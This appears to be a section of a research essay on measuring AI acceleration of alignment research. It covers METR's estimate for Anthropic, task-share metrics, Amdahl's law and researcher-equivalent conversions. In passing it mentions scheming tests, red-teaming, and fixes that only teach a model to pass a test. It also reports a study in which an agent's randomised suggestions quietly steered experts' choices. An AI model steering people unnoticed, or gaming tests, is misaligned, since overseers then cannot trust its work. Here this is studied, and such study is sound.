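That share matters even more for alignment research. Someone running sycophancy experiments may well have spent half the week coding before AI. A researcher who works mostly on conceptual questions might have spent a tenth of it, in which case an eightfold increase in code would give a speedup of only about 1.2x. An alignment team could rerun Kwa's calculation with its own merge records, using time diaries to replace his 50%. To keep dashboards out of the count, it could include only the code behind results the team reported, both for this year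 and for a year before AI wrote much of the code. The method would still miss any help AI gives with reading transcripts or criticising arguments.

### Trends in model capability

Another approach is to measure what researchers produce instead of studying the researchers themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models have been improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. The scores covered unreleased Anthropic models, but METR did not try these models itself.

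The public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) estimates the recent rate at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects possible error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa points out. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate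 the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the METR team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

The shape of the trend is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay finds that a jump also fits well if the pace then rose more modestly, to 1.63 times the earlier rate.

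nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, accepts the acceleration but questions its cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models had no such change until late 2025, and it was of about the same size. Perhaps Anthropic was just late in getting the full benefit of the same training method. On this view, its models should keep improving steadily at the new pace. If AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising. Epoch AI compares the same kinds of curve, a line with one break and several that steepen continuously, when it tests for acceleration. A year of data from one company is probably too little to separate them.

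METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Applying that share to the 1.9x pace gives a factor of about 1.7, which matches what Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI. The researchers METR interviewed gave different explanations. According to Brinsa, one said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments.

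Outsiders cannot settle this from the published material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders can at least argue about the trend in the index, as the amateur re-analyses show, but the 80% is a judgement based on evidence they can't check.

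None of this measures progress on alignment, even indirectly. A training method that halved sycophancy, or a proof that two tests for scheming fail independently, could leave a model's capability score unchanged. The index could also rise twice as fast while alignment research made no progress, which is the situation Carlsmith fears.

An alignment team would need its own series of measurements. Every quarter, an outside group could pick a failure that the team had not worked on, always in the same small model, and record how much staff time the team needed to halve it without damaging the model's general abilities. Using the same model each time would help distinguish improvements in the team's methods from changes in the models. However, the failures would have to be similarly difficult, and a team that became good at repairing an old small model might have learned little about the newest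 one. For conceptual work, outside experts could compare pairs of internal papers from different years without knowing the dates. How often the experts disagreed would help show how reliable these comparisons are.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic has had to use this kind of evidence to decide whether it has reached the doubling threshold in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy calls this threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company's assessment changed within months. In April 2026, the system card for Mythos Preview put the acceleration well short of a sustained doubling. In August, the company's public risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

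METR could also read the private version of the August report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of its leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

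In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued that week that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

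The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so the announcement does not commit Anthropic to the view that AI has already doubled the pace of progress. AI also need not supply the whole doubling. In Cotra's summary, it need only be a plausible cause, so progress could qualify even if AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of only 1.7. The labour gain needed for a doubling is easy to misjudge. Kwa expected the threshold to require a gain of about 3.5x because he applied the doubling to the speed of research. If it applies to capabilities as a whole, Greenblatt's figures imply about 5.3x.

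A developer should be wary of copying this wording into a usefulness threshold for alignment. The policy's threshold is a warning, and triggering it early leads to some unnecessary caution. A usefulness threshold marks the point at which a developer can rely on AI for safety work, so declaring it met too soon could leave the developer counting on help that does not exist. The developer would do better to omit "or expect" and wait until the gain has appeared in its own alignment team's finished work.

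## Counting the share of research tasks done by AI

A developer can also define the threshold as a share of the work, for example by requiring AI to do half of all alignment research. This avoids having to imagine how a month of research would go without AI, but the developer has to list the tasks, weight them, decide when AI counts as having done one, and then sample and grade the work.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a starting list of more than sixty tasks in AI research. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database economists use to track automation across about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too broad for this purpose, since one of its tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's tasks are much narrower; one is watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge.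 Epoch AI split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate the parts at very different times.

They also rate how much current AI automates each task, from 0 (it adds nothing) to 5 (it works with little or no human involvement). At 2, AI assists while a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective.

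### One month, nine percentages

In this invented example, a team spends a month trying to reduce sycophancy. It finishes 50 tasks, which would have taken 200 hours by hand, and its leader judges how much each kind of task contributed to the result.

| Kind of task | Number | Hours by hand | Share of value | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning test data | 24 | 24 | 5% | Unaided |
| Monitoring training runs | 10 | 20 | 5% | Unaided |
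| Writing experiment code | 10 | 50 | 20% | Led |
| Interpreting results | 4 | 36 | 30% | Assisted |
| Choosing which methods to test | 2 | 70 | 40% | None |

AI's share of this month's work can be anything from 10% to 96%.

| What counts as done by AI | By number of tasks | By hours | By value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided only | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Unaided or led | 88% | 47% | 30% |
| Unaided, led or assisted | 96% | 65% | 60% |

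Counting tasks is the easiest method but the least informative, because the team could raise AI's share by splitting each data-cleaning job in two. Weighting tasks by the hours they would take by hand makes the share harder to inflate in this way, but someone has to estimate those hours. Weighting tasks by value comes closest to measuring what the developer cares about, but two team leaders could easily disagree about how much a task is worth.

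*Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing it. Weighting tasks by number of sessions would therefore give data analysis too much weight.

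Deciding who led a task can be just as hard. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what an action causes) an AI agent to help them analyse data and recommend a policy. Without the specialists' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for four decisions about the analysis and for the recommendation. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half still rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

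If asked who had led the work, these specialists would probably have said that humans led most of it. An alignment team that relies on its members' memories could make the same mistake, especially on tasks such as interpreting results. It would do better to grade tasks from session logs. It could also occasionally randomise its agents' suggestions to see how often people follow them, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did.

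The sample also has to come from all of the team's work, including tasks done without AI. With 200 tasks drawn at random and a true share near half, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Disagreement between graders adds further error, so at least two people should grade some of the same tasks.

### OpenAI's success rates

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates for part of this calculation, the rate at which its coding agents completed tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

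The agents' success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that delivers a finished model's answers to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

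For similar figures in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks and the outcome of 20 is unclear. A 46% success rate among the other 80 means about 37 successes, so the true total could be between 37 and 57. Leaving out uncertain tasks would matter more in alignment research. If nobody can tell whether an agent's argument about three tests for scheming is sound, the task isn't counted, and the success rate describes only the work that was easy to check.

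The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. At a 46% success rate, agents complete 23% of all two-to-four-hour tasks unaided if researchers delegate half of them, and about 9% if they delegate a fifth.

This choice can also distort the trend. People who come to trust their agents may hand over harder tasks, which lowers the success rate even as the agents do more of the work. If agents complete 15 of 20 delegated tasks one month and 30 of 60 later in the year, their success rate falls from 75% to 50% but their output doubles. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so its figures may understate how much the agents have improved. But people also learn which tasks their agents fail at and stop delegating them, which raises the success rate without any improvement in the agents. A developer could separate these effects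 by giving agents a random sample of all tasks each month, including those staff would have kept for themselves.

OpenAI has also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list, weighting it by tokens. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. Technical help and monitoring had grown noticeably by August, while high-level planning remained a very small share. People probably do delegate less planning than other work, but tokens are a poor weight for planning because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and save a month of work.

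### Anthropic's shares of work and code

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, which probably lets the company grade far more work than its staff could read. But a model given only written records might credit Claude with leading a project whose direction two people had settled in an unrecorded conversation. It might also misjudge research quality in the same ways Claude does. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures. These evaluators could regrade a random sample by hand and publish how often they agree with the models.

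Claude's share of code is much higher. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the share as 80% in June.

These percentages are a poor measure of speed. Benzinga reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of merged code in August, when Anthropic did not yet think its research was twice as fast. A 2025 post at Redwood Research had already guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of code with little effort and very little value.

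The figures for AI's share of code and for growth in code output are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code after output per contributor had risen eightfold, the 20% written by people would be 1.6 times as much code per contributor as before the rise. Either Anthropic's staff now write more code by hand than they did before AI, which seems unlikely, or the two figures are based on different ways of counting code.

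### Amdahl's law

If tasks are weighted by hours of human work, the share done by AI sets a limit on how much research can speed up. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time by hand, and AI makes a share *f* of that time *s* times faster. The accelerated part now takes f/s, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

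speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For the researcher who spent half her old week coding and then coded four times faster, *f* is 0.5 and *s* is 4, so her speedup is 1.6x. If her coding became 100 times faster, the speedup would be 1.98x. As *s* grows, f/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), or 2x, so automating half her work can at most double her overall speed.

The limit on the speedup is 5x when AI does 80% of the work, 10x at 90% and 20x at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the limit, as does going from zero to 50%. A grading error of a few points barely changes the limit when AI does a quarter of the work, but at 90% it could change it by a factor of two.

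Actual speedups are lower because people have to explain tasks, check the results and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, or half an hour to explain and check if an agent does it. At OpenAI's 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, delegating would take her 2.12 hours on average (0.5 + 0.54 × 3) if she starts again from scratch after a failure. That is only 1.4 times faster than doing the task by hand. At a 79% success rate, it would be about 2.7 times faster, and at 25% only 1.1 times. If such tasks filled half her week, the 46% rate would speed up the whole week by about 1.17x. These figures may be too low because half-finished work is often worth keeping. They also assume that she notices every failure, which is optimistic for research.

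The work AI leads may explain only a small part of Anthropic's speedup. If Anthropic's 26% is a share of the hours the work would have taken before AI, AI-led work alone can account for a speedup of at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35x. But Lifland and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic implies a labour gain of about 3.7x at Greenblatt's central exponents. If both estimates are roughly right, much of the gain has to come from work that AI assisted without leading, or from work that people took on only because AI had made it take less effort.

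### Cheap tasks change the list

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Measured by the hours the work would take by hand, coding made up 50% of the example researcher's old week, 80% of her new week, and 90% once she added the dashboard.

With a 90% share and AI-assisted tasks going 9.2 times faster, the formula gives a speedup of 5.1x. This is correct for the new list of tasks, but the value of her week has only doubled. A commenter at Redwood Research calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes which work a company does.

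A developer can keep new kinds of work from inflating AI's share of research tasks by fixing the task list in advance. It could record everything an alignment team did in a month before AI was much help, along with the hours each task took, and then assess every year how much of that month's work AI could do. New work such as building dashboards would not count unless the team had already been doing it by hand. But an old list gradually becomes less representative of what the team does. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may never need to write a memo summarising their findings if they can communicate with one another in other ways. A developer could therefore report AI's share of both the old list and a current one. A widening gap between the two would show that much of AI's apparent share came from new work.

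OpenAI notes that as AI takes over more research tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. An alignment team could hand most of its current tasks to AI and still progress only as fast as a few people can judge arguments.

### Tracking time and spending

A task share depends heavily on these choices, so it helps to check it against other records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes fourteen metrics for this purpose. It stresses that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics are most useful together.

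One measure is how researchers divide their time, which software would record automatically. Companies would still have to build the software and deal with staff privacy. Time records can show whether people are moving from writing code to checking it, but they can miss automation completely. The researcher in the example spent 20 hours a week coding both before and after AI, while her output of code quadrupled. Companies would therefore also need to count what people and agents produced.

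Another measure is the capital share, the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to computing power. If AI replaces staff, this percentage should rise. Some OpenAI researchers' agents already cost up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. But the capital share includes computing power for experiments as well as inference. A team that spends $1 million on people and $1 million on computing power has a capital share of 50%. If it buys another $2 million of training runs, the share rises to 75%, even though AI does no more of the research. Falling inference prices could lower the share and hide real automation.

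Chan and colleagues also propose recording how companies divide computing power among activities, which would solve much of this problem. A shift towards internal inference would be better evidence of automation than a rise in total spending. They suggest that governments collect both figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval would also help, because a company that says AI leads its research can be expected to let it take significant actions without approval.

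For alignment, Chan and colleagues' most useful recommendation is that companies compare how far they have automated safety research and capabilities research. Safety teams could answer the same productivity questions as the teams that train new models. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between the two, but they suspect safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. Companies can't make this comparison using a company-wide figure such as Anthropic's 26%, because a small alignment team could have a share near zero without changing the average much.

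### A task list for alignment research

Such a comparison needs a task list that covers alignment work. Epoch AI's six phases are a reasonable way to organize that list, and the right-hand column below sketches the alignment tasks that would fall under each phase.

| Phase | General AI development | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing projects and dividing resources | Choosing which failures to study, including ones no model has yet shown |
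| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Defining what would count as scheming, and what evidence would rule it out |
| Build | Code and datasets | Tests that a model cannot easily recognise as tests |
| Run | Training runs, hardware and serving | Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave |
| Analyse | Results of experiments and deployment | Examining a model's internal workings, and checking whether a fix removed a fault or only taught the model to pass the test |
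| Communicate | Findings and decisions | Explaining the remaining risk to the people who decide on release |
| No obvious phase | | Proving theorems about debate, finding the flaw in an argument, and combining evidence into one verdict |

Much empirical alignment research overlaps with the middle column, so general figures are some guide to it. An agent that can monitor a training run can do it for a better chatbot or a less sycophantic one. AI has also become good at reproducing published results when it has the code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on a benchmark for this rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Some research judgement can also be measured. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, in which Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the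 time in November 2025 and 64% the following April.

Existing evaluations cover the rest of the right-hand column much less. Chan and colleagues observe that these evaluations focus mainly on software engineering, and they name red-teaming and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as examples of safety tasks that need more evaluations. The final row probably has the least coverage, since it consists largely of conceptual and formal work that produces neither a trained model nor a test score. If a team used the general list unchanged, graders would have to put this work under "analyse", where it fits poorly, or leave it out.

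Weighting tasks by hours also works poorly for alignment. Suppose AI does 95% of the work behind a safety verdict by building and running the three tests for scheming, and a person spends the other 5% deciding whether the tests fail independently. If she gets this wrong, the team could understate the risk a hundredfold, however carefully the AI ran the tests.

A developer could therefore set a separate minimum for each kind of work instead of one overall percentage. It might require AI to lead at least half the hours spent on each of three activities: running experiments, criticising arguments, and combining evidence. Outside researchers would grade a random sample of each. The developer should also identify the tasks it intends to reserve for people, such as approving a release. Otherwise AI's share could rise simply because people had stopped checking its work.

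## Converting AI copies into human researchers

A developer that wants to count its AI labour in human-researcher equivalents has to work out how many copies of a model its chips can run and how many of those copies would replace one person. The arithmetic is simple, but it can overstate the developer's research capacity by thousands of researchers when the developer orders more chips.

### From chips to researchers

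Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate the number of copies as A × K / c. K is the computing power available for inference, c is a copy's running cost, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Twice the chips, or algorithms that are twice as good, allow twice as many copies. Converting the copies into people takes three more factors:

researcher equivalents = copies × speed × hours × quality

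Speed is how fast a copy does a task compared with a person. Hours is the copy's weekly running time divided by the person's weekly working time. Quality is the value of the copy's finished work compared with the same amount of work by a specified kind of researcher.

In a hypothetical example, an alignment team has chips that produce 100,000 tokens a second. Each copy writes 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour. A copy needs 120,000 tokens to do what takes an experienced research engineer an hour, so it works three times as fast. It also runs 168 hours a week, compared with the engineer's 40. The team checks a sample of finished experiments and judges them a fifth as valuable as the engineer's.

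| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 100,000 / 100 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 3 | 3,000 |
| Hours | 168 / 40 = 4.2 | 12,600 |
| Quality | 0.2 | 2,520 engineers |

The answer applies only to engineers. Compared with a senior researcher who decides which failures to study, the same copies might have a quality factor of zero, or of 0.01, which would make them worth 126 people. Multiplying by quality also assumes that five mediocre pieces of work can replace a good one. That may be true of routine tests, but five weak arguments that a model is safe do not add up to a strong one.

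Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's chips could produce about 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day in 2025, and converts these tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 typically needed for a software task that takes a person an hour, between 100,000 and a million, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

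Epoch AI applies its figure only to tasks that AI can already do. The second method is better because it counts tokens only for tasks the model has finished. Under the first, a model that wrote nonsense at the same rate would count as just as many workers. Even the second method leaves a tenfold range. If the copies in the example needed a million tokens for an hour's work instead of 120,000, the team would have about 300 engineers instead of 2,520.

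A single total also doesn't distinguish many slow copies from a few fast ones. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized* converts 23 million tokens a second into about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second each, but the same chips might instead run fewer, faster streams. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives number and speed separately, starting from 30,000 AIs that are each as good as a top expert and think 30 times as fast as a human. Multiplying these figures gives 900,000 experts, but that many experts thinking at normal human speed would probably achieve less than the 30,000 fast AIs.

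### What an agent-workday counts

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday covers only part of this conversion. OpenAI added up the time its agents ran, divided by eight hours, and compared the result with the labour of its research organisation in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the staff's total working time. The organisation includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the ratio does not describe a typical scientist.

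*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the agents as producing more than three days of research output for each human day. But the figure measures the agents' running time, not their output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full agent-workday. If a new model finished the same tasks in half the time, the ratio would fall to 1.55, even though the agents had done the same work.

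Running time is also easy to accumulate. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, users at the 99th percentile within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across parallel agents, equivalent to at least 7.5 eight-hour workdays per person.

To convert 3.1 agent-workdays into a number of researchers, OpenAI would have to supply the speed and quality factors. If its agents work three times as fast as people and their output is a tenth as valuable, they add the equivalent of 0.9 researchers for each human researcher on staff. If their output is half as valuable, they add 4.7. OpenAI itself does not expect overall progress to increase as fast as metrics like agent-workdays.

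### Why copies are worth less than people

Even an accurate count of researchers would overstate the gain in research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that doing the same research twice is mostly worthless, whereas a factory that makes the same product twice has twice as much to sell. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful work to do at the same time and then combine the results.

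Some of the work has to happen in order. Suppose a method for reducing sycophancy needs three rounds of training, each lasting two days, and each round depends on the results of the last. The training will take six days whether ten copies or ten thousand work on the project. More chips allow more projects to run at the same time, but they may not shorten any of them.

Coordination should be easier for AI than for people. New copies start with the same knowledge, so they don't need years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. *Before smart AI* describes an AI that splits into ten copies, follows ten lines of thought, and then reads all ten before splitting again. Trammell expects the move from human to machine researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. He still expects a limit, because the copies have to combine their findings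 and avoid repeating each other's work.

The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also gives them similar ideas and errors. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A formula from statistics shows how severe the loss can be. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgements of N copies is only as informative as averaging this many independent judgements:

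N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred copies are equivalent to about 4.8 independent reviewers, and no number of copies can be equivalent to more than five. Human reviewers also make correlated errors, but copies of one model probably do so more often. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make teams of AIs more varied than human teams by training the copies differently.

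Copies also share compute for experiments. If a team's chips can handle 20 training runs at once, a thousand copies that each have an idea to test will have to queue, and most of them will be choosing between ideas instead of testing them. Running the copies itself takes up chips that the team could otherwise use for experiments.

### Diminishing returns

Economists often represent these losses with a single exponent, λ. The rate of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because a value below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts. At λ = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3, and multiplying the number by 100 speeds it up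 by a factor of 100^0.4, or about 6.3.

| λ | Basis | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss from working in parallel | 100x | 10,000x |
| 0.75 | Assumption for research in general | 32x | 1,000x |
| 0.4 | Estimate from a chess program | 6.3x | 40x |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the value of 0.75 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The estimate of about 0.4 comes from human work on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. *GATE* (2025), which sets out Epoch AI's model of the economics of automation, uses that estimate as a rough guide and multiplies it by 0.35, because extra spending buys a less than proportional increase in labour. The result is 0.14, at which a hundred times the money yields only 1.9 times the progress. A value of 0.14 is too low for counting copies, since a developer with enough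 chips can start another copy without recruiting anyone.

None of these values comes from alignment research or from experiments with AI copies, and they may already reflect shortages of computing power. At λ = 0.4, a hundredfold increase in copies increases labour 6.3x. Applying Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 to allow for fixed experiment compute reduces this to about 2.8x. But if the Stockfish programmers' progress was already limited by the computers they had for testing, this second step counts the same limit twice.

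A constant λ can't hold at every scale. If λ is 0.4, a laboratory of 10,000 people would achieve only as much as one of its researchers working 40 times faster, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, a laboratory growing from 1,000 to 10,000 people would speed up by 2.5x, as the same exponent implies. A developer should therefore use λ to estimate the effect of enlarging an existing team, and even then with care. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided work first, so each further increase would help less.

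Trammell has a more basic objection to a constant λ, which implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can work together productively. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work, so extra copies past that limit add nothing until the technology improves.

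### Agents that run out of ideas

A limit can also come from the AI's ability. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower apples, while a person picks slowly and can reach them all. Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. If x_A and x_H are spending on agents and humans, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which they find apples, then:

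apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1).

| Units of spending | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, humans only |
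|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 65% | 82% |
| 4 | 61% | 67% |
| 8 | 60% | 45% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but they have almost stopped making progress by the fourth unit, and people overtake them soon after the fifth. With these figures, the best plan is to spend about 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people. Someone who measured only the first unit would conclude that agents were much better researchers.

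Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that the agents of March 2026 could advance a well-studied optimisation problem as far as a professional would in a week to a month. They argue that one agent can match one person, but that two agents would achieve less than two people. Under N^λ, by contrast, every doubling of copies speeds up progress by the same factor.

Their evidence comes from work on making AI training more efficient. In an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model in two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of about 11%. In a public contest to train such a model as fast as possible, two improvements credited to AI saved roughly 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people developed, saved 21%.

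Models have improved since then and can probably reach more ideas. This fits the theory, which predicts a jump with each new generation. If new models arrive before the old ones have run out of ideas, a company's progress may look smooth. The basic theory also leaves out human discoveries, which can bring more ideas within the agents' reach. It is still a useful warning for an alignment team that has watched agents make quick progress on sycophancy for a week. The team should let them continue for another month before multiplying that week's results by the number of copies it can afford.

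### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews that asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a very large AI workforce. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee, each with that person's skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies a company's cognitive labour by 900. Computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company has enough extra chips to run the copies.

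The researchers expected AI progress to become roughly 2 to 20 times faster. One thought three years of progress would still take two years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three. If 900 times the labour produces these speedups, the implied exponent is 0.10 for a 2-fold speedup and 0.44 for a 20-fold speedup. These exponents include the effect of compute limits and treat 30 times the speed as equivalent to 30 times the staff, so they are not pure estimates of λ.

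Most of the five researchers saw the time experiments take to run as the main bottleneck. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. With more thinking, researchers could use those chips better by removing bugs, stopping failed runs early and testing ideas on small models. However, some methods work only at large scale. One researcher's example was training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but might not have improved its smaller predecessors.

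They disagreed widely about the rest. Estimates of the gain from bug-free experiments ranged from 5% to 5x. One researcher thought better allocation of staff and chips could speed up projects by 10x to 100x, while another put the gain at 5%. Another concern was that copies might not divide the work well and would "just create more work for each other", for instance by having to review one another's code.

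The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks, and were about capabilities research. When the copies are working on a proof about debate, the similarity of their ideas would probably limit them more than waiting for experiments.

### Thousands of years of work every week

While leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, Leike said in a podcast interview that automated alignment researchers could do thousands of years of work every week. Doing even one thousand years of work a week would take 52,000 people. The team in the invented example would need about 21 times as many chips to match 52,000 engineers.

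For an alignment team of 50, this is about 1,040 times as much labour, or 20 years of the team's work every week. At λ = 0.75, progress would be about 180 times faster. At λ = 0.4 it would be 16 times faster, so each week would bring about four months of progress. Both results apply λ far outside the conditions in which anyone has estimated it, but even a 16x speedup would be enormous for a safety plan.

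The gain would vary greatly between problems. Parallel attempts help most when one success is enough and people can easily recognise it. Suppose the task is to find a prompt that makes a model misbehave, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 have a 99% chance. Searching for a proof that a computer can check is similar. If the copies all overlook the same approach, though, the attempts are not independent, and the chance of success rises much more slowly.

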